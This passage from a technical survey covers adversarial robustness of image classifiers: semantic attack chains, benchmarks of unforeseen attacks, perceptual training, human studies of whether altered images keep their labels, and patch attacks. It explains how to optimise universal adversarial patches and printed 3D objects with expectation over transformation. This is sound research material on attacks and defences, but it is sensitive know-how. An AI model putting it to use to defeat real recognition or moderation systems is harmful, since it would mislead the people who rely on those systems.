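Chaining the changes widens the gap. When all five are applied in the learned order, the ordinary ImageNet network keeps 20.6% accuracy and the adversarially trained one keeps 9.0%. The result reverses when the attacker can also add l-infinity noise. A chain of hue, saturation and noise reduces the ordinary network to 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one to 13.9%. With all five changes plus noise, the figures are 0% and 2.8%. Norm-bounded training therefore still helps against an attacker who can combine semantic changes with noise, but only slightly when the chain is long.

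*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) set up a leaderboard that reports results for both AutoAttack and these chains. It ranks models by accuracy against the full chain, including the noise. The top three models on each test set were as follows ("composite training" means training on the chains themselves):

| Test set and model | No attack | AutoAttack | Five semantic changes | Five changes and noise |
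|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, composite training | 59.96% | 20.94% | 36.21% | 11.65% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, l-infinity training | 62.42% | 28.94% | 8.95% | 3.13% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, l-infinity training | 68.41% | 38.14% | 9.82% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, composite training | 85.37% | 41.92% | 70.33% | 21.70% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-20, l-infinity training | 85.64% | 56.85% | 22.21% | 6.56% |
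| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, l-infinity training | 88.74% | 66.10% | 17.37% | 4.88% |

Among the models with l-infinity training, a better AutoAttack score brings almost no additional semantic robustness. On ImageNet, the WideResNet scores more than nine points higher than the ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, but less than one point higher under the semantic chain. On CIFAR-10, the model with the higher AutoAttack score, which trained on 100 million extra synthetic images, does worse against the semantic chain.

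Hsiung and colleagues took the ten best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at the time and compared their ranking under AutoAttack with their ranking under the chains. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for the semantic chain and 0.38 for the full chain. (Their longer paper gives the 0.16 for a different comparison, between random and learned orders.) They conclude that a ranking based only on norm-bounded attacks is biased and incomplete. The very low semantic scores are more convincing evidence than the correlations, because with ten models even a true correlation of zero would often produce a value of 0.38 by chance.

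### Training on the semantic changes themselves

The composite training in the table is Hsiung and colleagues' generalised adversarial training (GAT). GAT keeps the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training but replaces the pixel attack with a chain of the five semantic changes and l-infinity noise. Training starts from a network already trained against l-infinity noise, because training from scratch was unstable. For each batch, GAT picks an order for the attacks and runs each one for seven steps. The chain runs to the end even if the network misclassifies a picture partway through, so every training picture contains all six changes.

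Running six attacks of seven steps each takes 42 gradient computations before each model update. On ImageNet, training took about three days on 64 V100 GPUs, or roughly 4,600 GPU-hours, even though Hsiung and colleagues saved time by using random attack orders. On CIFAR-10, learning the order instead of using random orders raised the training time for a ResNet-50 from 16 to 28 hours on eight GPUs. It improved accuracy against the full chain from 18.8% to 21.8% but made hardly any difference against the semantic chain.

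GAT also loses some of the robustness it started with. On the ImageNet leaderboard, it scores eight points lower than the l-infinity network under AutoAttack and 27 points higher against the semantic chain. The longer paper reports 38.9% for that chain instead of the leaderboard's 36.21%, with a spread of two points between runs.

Against an attacker who makes only one semantic change, though, the ordinary network is about as accurate as GAT or more accurate. It has 50.9% accuracy under the hue attack, compared with 51.0% for GAT. The figures are 68.2% and 56.5% under rotation, and 71.8% and 58.1% under contrast. GAT loses a smaller share of its correct answers in each case, but its accuracy without an attack is 16 points lower. GAT is clearly more accurate only when the attacker combines several changes or adds noise.

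A method that needs less computation achieves much of the gain. Hsiung and colleagues applied random semantic changes to the CIFAR-10 training pictures in advance, without optimising them, and then ran ordinary adversarial training on the altered pictures. This raised the accuracy of an l-infinity-trained WideResNet against the semantic chain from 8.1% to 47.5%, compared with 67.8% for GAT with random orders. The simpler method was more accurate than GAT on unaltered pictures (85.4% against 83.4%), but about half as accurate against the full chain (9.8% against 20.1%).

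Both recipes train on the same kinds of change used in the test, so GAT's score against hue and rotation is comparable to an l-infinity network's score under AutoAttack. GAT's score does not measure how it would handle warping, new backgrounds or any other change missing from its training.

### Where norm-bounded training does help

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, reached a more favourable result with a different set of attacks. Their test suite, ImageNet-UA, uses attacks that the defender is not supposed to train on. The 2019 version has six:

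- **L1** limits the sum of all the pixel changes, so the attacker can concentrate them on a few pixels.
- **Elastic** moves pixels about and smooths the movement, much like stAdv.
- **JPEG** changes the frequency coefficients that an ordinary compressed image file stores.
- **Fog** and **Snow** adjust the settings of programs that draw weather over the picture.
- **Gabor** overlays striped noise and adjusts its direction and other properties.

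A later version has eight core attacks, so its scores aren't comparable with those below. For each attack, Kang and colleagues measured accuracy at six strengths and divided it by the accuracy that training on that attack can achieve. A score of 100 means the network does as well as a specialised defence. They then averaged the scores over the six attacks. The networks are ResNet-50s for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the l-infinity column gives the equivalent score for l-infinity attacks.

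| Training | Accuracy, no attack | l-infinity score | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, up to 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| l-infinity, up to 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, up to 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, up to 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, up to 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l-2, up to 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

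L-infinity training at 4/255 triples the network's score on unseen attacks. Raising the training strength from 8/255 to 16/255 further improves the l-infinity score but lowers the score on unseen attacks. Kang and colleagues interpret this as the network fitting l-infinity noise while getting worse at everything else. A developer who tested only with l-infinity attacks would choose the network trained at 16/255, although the one trained at 4/255 handles unseen attacks better and makes fewer mistakes on unaltered pictures.

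Training with an l-2 limit did best and improved the scores substantially on every attack except Fog. Training on l-2 and l-infinity attacks together took twice the computation and raised the average only from 50.7 to 50.9. Specialised training does far better than any of these averages, scoring above 80 on each attack.

Differences between the attacks help explain the conflict with Hsiung and colleagues' results. An ordinary network often still classifies an image correctly after a change with only one setting, such as a hue shift or a rotation, so norm-bounded training can add little robustness and can reduce accuracy. JPEG and Elastic have thousands of settings, and ordinary networks do much worse against them (a ResNet-50 scores 1.8 on JPEG), so the training has more room to help. L1 is itself a norm limit, so part of the average measures transfer between norms. Kang and colleagues also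 used targeted attacks with random target classes, which are easier to resist than the untargeted attacks in Hsiung and colleagues' tests.

Some training methods that don't use attacks also helped. AugMix, which trains the network on images altered by random mixtures of simple edits, raised the average score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered pictures. It raised the Fog score from 15.8 to 28.6 but left the JPEG score at 1.8. Training a larger network, a ResNeXt-101, on about a billion images raised its average score from 13.4 to 19.0. Both methods scored well below the best adversarial training, but they didn't reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures.

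### When resistance to one change weakens another

In an earlier study from the same group, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained each network on one type of attack (l-infinity, l-2, l-1, JPEG or elastic) and tested it against all five, using 32 combinations of type and strength.

Training on strong elastic attacks, which warp the image, generally made networks more robust to those attacks but less robust to every other type. So the trade-off runs in both directions, and a network can lose robustness to pixel noise while gaining robustness to geometric changes, as also happens with GAT.

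The l-2 networks again looked better than the l-infinity ones. At comparable strengths, l-2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than l-infinity training against l-infinity attacks, but higher accuracy against all the other types. This held across the range of strengths at which l-infinity training was useful.

A study that tests only one attack strength can easily give a misleading answer about whether robustness transfers. In the ImageNet-UA paper, Kang and colleagues plot the accuracy of a network trained against l-2 attacks as elastic attacks grow stronger. The network seems well protected under weak warping, but the protection is gone under strong warping.

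### One distance for many attacks

If training on each attack separately transfers poorly, a defender could instead look for one allowed set that contains many kinds of change. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, tries this with LPIPS, the learned measure of visual difference. LPIPS feeds both pictures through a neural network and compares the internal activations φ, so the allowed set becomes

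all x′ with ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε.

Slight warping, recolouring or noise can each fall within this limit. The activations can come from the network being trained or from a separate one, such as AlexNet, an early image classifier.

Hsiung and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 networks. The GAT network here used learned orders.

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Hue | Five semantic changes | Five changes and noise |
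|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 87.0% | 49.2% | 70.8% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 64.3% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet activations | 71.6% | 28.8% | 53.2% | 12.2% | 2.5% |
| GAT | 82.1% | 41.9% | 80.6% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Perceptual training protects against l-infinity noise, even though it doesn't limit the l-infinity size of the changes it trains on. It doesn't protect against the semantic chain, where both perceptually trained networks do worse than the l-infinity network and far worse than the ordinary one. When the attack changes only contrast, it succeeds on 5.7% of images against the version that uses its own activations, compared with 8.4% against the l-infinity network.

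This test is hard for perceptual training, which targets changes that people barely notice. The hue attack can turn every colour into its opposite, which probably puts many of the altered pictures outside the training limit. The figures also come from the designers of a competing defence. Perceptual training looks better in *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark that tests nine attack types, including stAdv and the colour attack ReColorAdv, at 20 strengths each. A network trained on a fast perceptual attack is among its leading CIFAR-10 entries, though the benchmark also includes perceptual attacks similar to the one used in training.

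### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The direct measurements of colour and rotation above used models published by 2022. The ImageNet ResNet-50 with l-infinity training scores about half as high under AutoAttack as RobustBench's current leader, so its 38.1% under a hue attack may not carry over to current models. The CIFAR-10 entries on CARBEN give some reason to doubt that newer models are much better, since the model that scored 66.10% under AutoAttack scored only 17.37% against the semantic chain.

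More recent work supports the general pattern but does not repeat that test on the current leaders. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that adversarial training generalises poorly to unseen attacks. It studies a defender who trains against one attack and later fine-tunes the network as new ones appear. Plain fine-tuning on a new attack reduces robustness to the old one.

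Their remedy rests on a bound. Let h(x) be the network's logits, and let C₁ and C₂ be the sets of altered pictures that two attacks allow. Then, with high probability, the gap between the network's average losses under the two attacks is at most

M · average over images of { max over C₁ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ + max over C₂ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ } + D.

M measures how fast the loss can change with the logits, and D shrinks as the number of images grows. If neither attack can move the logits far, both losses stay close to the loss on unaltered images and therefore close to each other. During training, Dai and colleagues penalize the distance that the known attack moves the logits. This penalty directly shrinks only one of the two terms, so the bound gives no guarantee against an attack that the defender hasn't seen, and the support for the penalty comes from experiments.

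In those experiments, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty raised the share of images that withstand all three attacks (l-2 noise, stAdv and ReColorAdv) by 5.48 percentage points. Training can therefore make a model somewhat more robust to a kind of change it has not seen, but training directly on that change helps much more.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests whether more training data helps instead. The models were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and the attacks alter images while keeping their content, for example with geometric masks or artistic renditions. The amount of data alone doesn't determine robustness, since some models trained on smaller, carefully chosen datasets are more robust than models trained on far more data.

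The closest test of strong recent models with norm-bounded training is a 2026 study by Reznik and colleagues, which compared the models with human judgments. The study used generated pictures instead of altered photographs, so it did not measure accuracy under a hue or rotation attack.

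## When does an altered image still show the same thing?

Every accuracy figure for a semantic attack depends on the assumption that the altered picture still deserves its original label, because robust accuracy is defined with the same label y for every allowed change. This is easy to justify under a norm limit if the budget is small enough that no perturbation within it changes what the picture shows. The original label then applies to every altered copy, and nobody has to check them.

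Limiting an attack to a range of hue shifts or rotations doesn't guarantee that the altered image still shows the same thing. A bus is still a bus after a hue shift turns it cyan, but a hue shift can also make an orange look much like a lemon, and ImageNet has separate classes for the two. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9. A contrast factor of zero turns a photo of a dog into a black rectangle, so a classifier that finds no dog in it is correct. Researchers who report a semantic attack therefore have to show separately that such cases don't inflate its success rate.

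### Distance and appearance

Norm limits assume that a small distance between two images is both necessary and sufficient for them to look alike. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that it is neither, because some images that look like the original lie outside the limit and some images within the limit do not look like the original.

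A slightly rotated or shifted image can still show the same thing while being far from the original in l-2 distance. In two CIFAR-10 examples, a network labels a transformed dog "cat" and a transformed horse "truck", while people still see the same animals. The transformation changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each picture and produced an l-2 distance of at least 15.83, more than 30 times the RobustBench limit. An attacker who stays within such a limit would never find these pictures, and training within it doesn't prepare a network for them.

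To test the second claim, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small pictures, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered pictures and another saw ordinary adversarial examples. A third group saw pictures that the researchers had altered, under the same kind of limit, to mislead people as well as the network. If separate groups give a picture and its altered copy different labels, the two don't show the same thing. The table gives the share of correct answers.

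| Limit | Pictures | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial examples | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-0, 4% to 5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l-2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

One of the researchers altered the digits by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, which is enough to add or erase a stroke.

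The other two limits are much larger than today's standard budgets. The l-2 limit of 6 is 12 times RobustBench's, and the l-infinity limit of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a lower limit might be sufficient, so their study shows that researchers need to check each budget on each kind of picture, but not that the standard CIFAR-10 budgets change labels. Too large a budget also harms the defender, because adversarial training teaches the network to keep a label that people would no longer give.

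Unaltered images of different digits can be close together. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in l-2 distance. Some digits of different classes are closer to each other in l-0, l-1 and l-2 distance than one example digit is to a noisy copy of itself. The l-infinity distance between that 7 and 9 is 0.996, almost the maximum, so a change within a modest l-infinity limit can't turn one image into the other.

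### Three demands on an altered picture

Researchers often call an attack "imperceptible" without specifying what people should fail to notice. The word can refer to three requirements, and attackers don't all need to meet the same ones.

| Demand | Question for a human judge | Attacker who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The label is preserved | What does this picture show? | Someone getting a banned picture past an automatic filter, to viewers who only have to recognise it |
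| The picture looks natural | Has anyone edited this picture? | Someone whose upload also goes to a human moderator who has never seen the original |
| The change goes unnoticed | Are these two pictures the same? | Someone replacing a picture in an archive whose owner may compare copies |

A bright green horse is still a horse, but it doesn't look natural. If an image generator replaces the meadow behind a horse with a convincing beach, the correct label is still "horse" and the picture looks natural, but anyone who has the original will notice the change. A realistic photograph of a cow also looks natural, but it isn't an adversarial example of a horse because it shows a different animal.

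The third demand, that people can't tell a copy from its original, is the strictest, because a copy that meets it will also get the same label and look equally natural. Small norm limits are meant to satisfy this demand, and so they preserve the label as well. Most attackers don't need a copy that close to the original. In an example from Sharif and colleagues, someone wears a disguise at an airport to mislead a surveillance system. The guards have no original to compare it with, but they can stop the wearer if they recognise the disguise.

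### A definition that depends on people

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. It starts with a picture x that has exactly one correct label, which the model f predicts. A transformation that isn't defined by a pixel norm turns x into x′. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

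1. People most often give x′ the same label as x.
2. The model gives x′ a different label.
3. When people rate how modified pictures look, the average ratings of altered and original pictures differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

Requiring a single correct label prevents an attacker from claiming success by moving the model from one valid answer to another, which could happen if a photograph shows both a ski and a mountain. Under the third condition, an altered picture only has to look as real as the photographs in the collection it came from. In ImageNet, many of those are old and badly lit.

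This definition requires images to look natural, so it excludes the green horse. But the classifier still gets the green horse wrong, and that would matter to anyone running an automatic filter.

### Six attacks in front of 346 people

SCOOTER is also a procedure for testing the third condition. Fazlija and colleagues found that many earlier papers on unrestricted attacks either included no check of how their pictures looked to people or used only automatic measures.

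The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 with l-infinity adversarial training at 4/255. They started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, each showing one object and no obvious editing. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models.

The 346 participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each participant then rated 50 real photographs and 50 successful adversarial examples from one attack, one at a time, on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

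SCOOTER uses an equivalence test to check whether two sets of pictures look equally real. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a study that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. The equivalence test starts from the assumption that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack passes only if this assumption can be rejected in both directions at the 5% level. Fazlija and colleagues chose this margin by simulation, drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three studies. The average rating of real photographs varied by up to about 0.2 points from its usual value.

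| Attack | Success against the network | Rating of altered pictures | Rating of real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
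| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. The smallest gap is more than five times the margin, so a shortage of ratings, which can also cause a failure, is unlikely to be the reason. AdvPP and ACA also made people less sure about the real photographs, and participants in those two studies took about 23 minutes instead of the usual 18 or 19.

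Across six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested, the more successful ones tended to be easier to spot. The rank correlation between success rate and rating gap is about 0.71, which suggests a trade-off, though six attacks are too few to be sure. They conclude, however, that an attack's success against the network doesn't correlate with how real its pictures look. In a seventh study, they tested a transfer attack that looks for the smallest budget that works. It had the smallest rating gap, about 1.0 points, but it fooled the network on only 3.6% of pictures and also failed the equivalence test.

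Some pictures looked less natural than those in the original papers, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the choice of target may be one reason. The attacks targeted a robust network, which can force an attacker to make cruder changes than an ordinary network would.

Participants rated only how modified each picture looked. They weren't asked what it showed, so the study didn't test whether the changes preserved the labels. This matters most for ACA, whose pictures only vaguely resemble the originals, according to Fazlija and colleagues.

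The participants were also unusually suspicious. Fazlija and colleagues advertised the study as a test of how well people detect modified images, trained participants to look for signs of editing, and showed them as many altered pictures as real ones. A moderator scrolling through ordinary uploads would probably miss more altered images. The sample was young, with a median age of 29, and disproportionately South African, and participants used their own screens, which varied in resolution. The gaps were still well above the margin when the researchers broke the ratings down by age and sex.

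A study with 50 usable participants costs about £215, including payments to people who fail the checks. That is modest compared with the computation some attacks need. Generating the ACA pictures, for example, would take roughly 124 GPU-hours at the 2.5 minutes per picture its designers report.

### Replacing the human judges

Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model released in 2024, rate every picture on the same scale. Rating a set of 2,966 pictures would cost about $4.90. GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs and negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the pictures from DiffAttack and the three colour attacks. But it rated only 61.4% of the ACA pictures and 29.5% of the AdvPP pictures negatively. GPT-4o can therefore detect obvious attacks cheaply, but its positive ratings mean little for the more convincing attacks, which are the ones researchers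 most need a reliable way to judge.

Automatic quality measures did worse. A ranking that combined eight of them put Natural Color Fool first, although people found its changes the most obvious, and AdvPP second to last. The number of pictures may partly explain this, because most of the eight measures compare the whole set of altered pictures with the whole set of originals. Natural Color Fool produced about 2,700 successful pictures and AdvPP only 241, and a small set can't match the variety of the originals.

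Measures that compare each picture with its own original have other weaknesses. One of the best known is SSIM (structural similarity), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical pictures. Sharif and colleagues calculated it for some awkward pairs:

| Pair | SSIM |
|---|---|
| A horse and the same horse after a small geometric change | 0.36 |
| An animal and the same picture with added noise | 0.77 |
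| The same animal and a different animal | 0.89 |
| A portrait and the same portrait with another person's face | 0.95 |

Combining measures doesn't necessarily help. A test that requires an altered image to pass two measures still rejects every image that either measure wrongly rejects, and a test that requires it to pass only one of them still accepts every image that either wrongly accepts.

### What LPIPS measures

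LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the distance that perceptual adversarial training uses as its limit. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced it because pixel distances often disagree with people. For example, blurring a picture makes an obvious visible difference but only a small l-2 change. LPIPS works as follows:

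1. Run both pictures through a network such as AlexNet and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of activations to length 1. Call the result a(x) for one picture and a(x′) for the other.
3. Subtract one list from the other, multiply each entry by a learned weight w, and take the squared length of the result.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

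In symbols, the distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ over layers of { average over positions of ‖w · (a(x) − a(x′))‖² },

where the multiplication by w is entry by entry.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgments. They collected about 484,000 judgments by showing people a 64-by-64-pixel patch with two distorted versions and asking which was closer to the original. They collected another 28,800 in a separate test, in which people saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. Distances based on network activations matched these judgments far better than older measures such as SSIM.

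LPIPS doesn't measure whether an altered image keeps its label. Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly so that people would judge low-level appearance instead of meaning, so the weights don't reflect whether an object has become something else. LPIPS also averages over positions, so changing the 3 on a speed-limit sign to an 8 adds little to the distance because it affects a small part of the picture, while a new background adds a lot, even if the main object stays the same. And because LPIPS always compares a picture with its original, it doesn't measure whether the picture looks natural on its own.

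How well LPIPS matches human judgments also depends on the type of change. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice* (2024) reports LPIPS scores between 0.587 and 0.837 for six categories of distortion. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect 1 is out of reach because people sometimes disagree. Using a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily help. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes 2022 research in which features from more accurate classifiers could match human judgments less well. Fazlija and colleagues tested LPIPS and 14 similar measures on the SCOOTER pictures, and none reliably matched the human ratings for all six attacks.

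### Letting judges decide the label

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without a distance measure. Attackers could submit any picture, and people would decide what it showed. Models had to tell birds from bicycles, but could abstain.

Attackers would receive the model's code and parameters. To break a defence, they needed one picture that all the judges agreed was clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle, but that the model labelled as the other. A model also had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, so defenders couldn't win by always abstaining. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money, and the rest would go to attackers.

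At least three judges would review each picture. Every judge had to be certain that one class was present and the other absent. The object had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the picture. Defenders could appeal to a review board if they thought a picture was ambiguous.

Before the contest, defenders would face a warm-up round with three fixed attacks. Brown and colleagues expected some defenders to beat these attacks without making their models any more robust. Their example defense stops two of the three by adding random noise to the image and returning only 0 or 1 as each class's score. In an open contest, attackers could adapt to such tricks.

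The contest rules impose only one of the three demands on an altered picture, that its label is clear. A similar contest about horses would accept a picture of a green horse or a picture made from scratch.

Requiring every judge to agree makes the labels trustworthy but excludes many pictures. Reznik and colleagues found that two people agreed 81.3% of the time on generated pictures with two possible labels. If judges choose independently between two labels, three people fail to agree 1.5 times as often as two, so requiring three to agree would exclude about 28% of those pictures. The contest would also exclude a photograph of a bird half hidden by leaves, even if every judge recognised the bird.

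## How do patch attacks work?

A patch attack replaces a small region of the picture and leaves everything else alone. The result depends on the patch's content p and on a mask M, a grid the size of the picture with a 1 at every pixel the patch covers and a 0 at every other pixel. The attacked image is

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where M is 0 the original picture x remains, and where M is 1 only the patch is visible. A norm-bounded attack adds a small amount to each original value, so the original always shows through. Under the mask, the original values drop out of the formula, and the only limit on p is that its values must lie between 0 and 1.

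The attacker can optimise the patch's content, position and shape. Content is the easiest for an attacker with the model's gradients, because PGD needs only a new projection step. Position is harder because a patch moves in whole pixels, so there is no gradient to follow, and attackers usually try many positions and keep the best. Most attacks fix the shape in advance, often as a square.

### One picture or every picture

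Some patches are made for a single picture, while a universal patch has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen. Let A(p, x, l) be the picture x with patch p pasted at location l, and let J again be the model's loss. An attacker who makes a new patch for each picture aims for

the average over x of { the maximum over p and l of J(A(p, x, l), y) },

whereas an attacker with one universal patch aims for

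the maximum over p of { the average over x and l of J(A(p, x, l), y) }.

A universal patch needs at least as many pixels as a patch made for a known picture to have the same effect, because an attacker who knows the picture could always use the universal patch and put it where it does the most damage. But the attacker can make a universal patch once and use it anywhere. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a dataset of universal patches, surveys earlier attacks, including one whose patches change the model's answer only for chosen classes.

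### The toaster patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the universal patch. They looked for the content p that maximises

the average over x, l and t of log P(target class | A(p, x, l, t)),

where t is a random scaling and rotation of the patch. The training works roughly as follows:

1. Draw some training photographs, with a random location, size and angle for each.
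2. Scale and rotate the patch accordingly and paste it into each photograph.
3. Compute the average log-probability of the target class, and its gradient with respect to the patch's own pixels.
4. Change the patch in the direction that raises the average, then start again with new photographs and placements.

The logarithm makes training focus on photographs where the patch fails. Raising the target's probability from 1% to 2% on one photograph adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 100% on another.

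In Brown and colleagues' best-known demonstration, the VGG-16 network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker of their patch next to the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had trained the patch on five ImageNet networks at once, including VGG-16. According to *PatchCleanser* (2021), a concurrent attack called LaVAN (localized and visible adversarial noise) also used full access to the model, but its patches worked only in digital images.

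Brown and colleagues believe that the patch exploits the way classifiers choose a single label. A photograph may contain several objects, so the network has to learn which one stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object. To test whether an ordinary picture of a toaster would do the same, they pasted a photograph of a real one into the scenes, and it worked much less well than the patch at the same size.

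The patch was less effective against models it had not been trained on. Brown and colleagues also trained patches on four networks and tested them on the fifth. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) concluded from those results that such patches rarely fool the fifth network when they cover less than 10% of the picture. The printed patch sometimes fooled a commercial image-recognition app too, but only when it filled a large part of the frame.

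People can easily see the patch, so it doesn't meet the strictest requirement for an altered image, that nobody notices the change. Brown and colleagues argue that this may not matter, because many systems run without anyone checking each input, and a person who sees the patch may take it for art. They also disguised some patches by keeping them close to a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign, and these kept much of their effectiveness.

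### Expectation over transformation

Averaging over random placements is an application of a more general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it because ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after a small change of viewpoint. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations that the picture may undergo on its way to the classifier, and maximises

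the average over t in T of { log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) }.

Here d measures the visible difference between the transformed pictures, and λ sets its weight. Brown and colleagues drop this penalty for their basic patch because they don't try to hide the patch. The attacker can't compute the average over all transformations exactly, so they draw a fresh sample of transformations at each step and follow the gradient for that sample, much as a developer trains a network on small batches of data.

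For flat pictures, Athalye and colleagues used random scaling, rotation, shifts, noise and a brightness change that adds the same amount to every pixel. Each of these has the form t(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix that moves and blends pixels and b is a constant, so the gradient through it is easy to compute. For objects they planned to print, they added lighting that multiplies the pixel values, camera noise and errors in the printer's colours. Brown and colleagues' random transformations covered only position, scale and rotation.

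In simulation, Athalye and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target class. Over 1,000 random transformations per picture, an Inception-v3 network chose the target class 96.4% of the time on average. They also printed two objects in 3D and photographed each 100 times from many angles:

| Object | Target class | Labelled as the target | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
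| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

In a rotation attack the attacker picks the angle, but with EOT the attacker can't control it and needs a pattern that works at most angles. This is harder, and Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. The attacker also has to guess the range of transformations the pattern will face. Brown and colleagues advise anyone trying their printed sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

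### Patches and the l-0 norm

A 20 by 20 patch changes at most 400 pixels, so it lies inside the l-0 ball of size 400, the set of all changes to at most 400 pixels. The ball also contains every scattered change of that size. In a 224 by 224 picture, a 20 by 20 square has 42,025 possible positions, while the number of ways to choose any 400 pixels has more than 1,000 digits. An l-0 budget limits how many pixels change but not where they are. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) makes a similar point about the l-1 norm, whose budget limits the total change but not how the attacker distributes it.

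Patches are a subset of the l-0 ball, so the best patch can't beat the best attack that can change the same number of pixels anywhere in the image. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) ran both kinds of attack on an ordinary VGG-16, using random search with at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Allowed change | Pixels | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
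| Any pixels | 150 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| One 20 by 20 square | 400 | 87.8% | 2,160 | 429 |

The square has 2.7 times as many pixels, yet the attack fails on about one picture in eight. Part of the shortfall comes from the search, since LOAP (location-optimised adversarial patches), a white-box attack that uses PGD to optimise the patch's content, succeeded on 98.3% of pictures with squares of the same size. On a ResNet-50, though, LOAP succeeded on only 82.2%, while changing 50 freely chosen pixels cut that network's accuracy to 4.2%.

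Gradients are less useful for choosing scattered pixels than for designing a patch. With 50 free pixels on VGG-16, a white-box version of PGD reduced accuracy to 13.0%, while random search reduced it to 1.8%. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the discrete structure of the l-0 ball, which suits gradient methods badly. Once a patch's position is fixed, its allowed contents form a continuous box, like an l-infinity ball with a budget of 1 on those pixels. This is probably why the white-box attack works better on patches.

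#### Why connected pixels can survive printing

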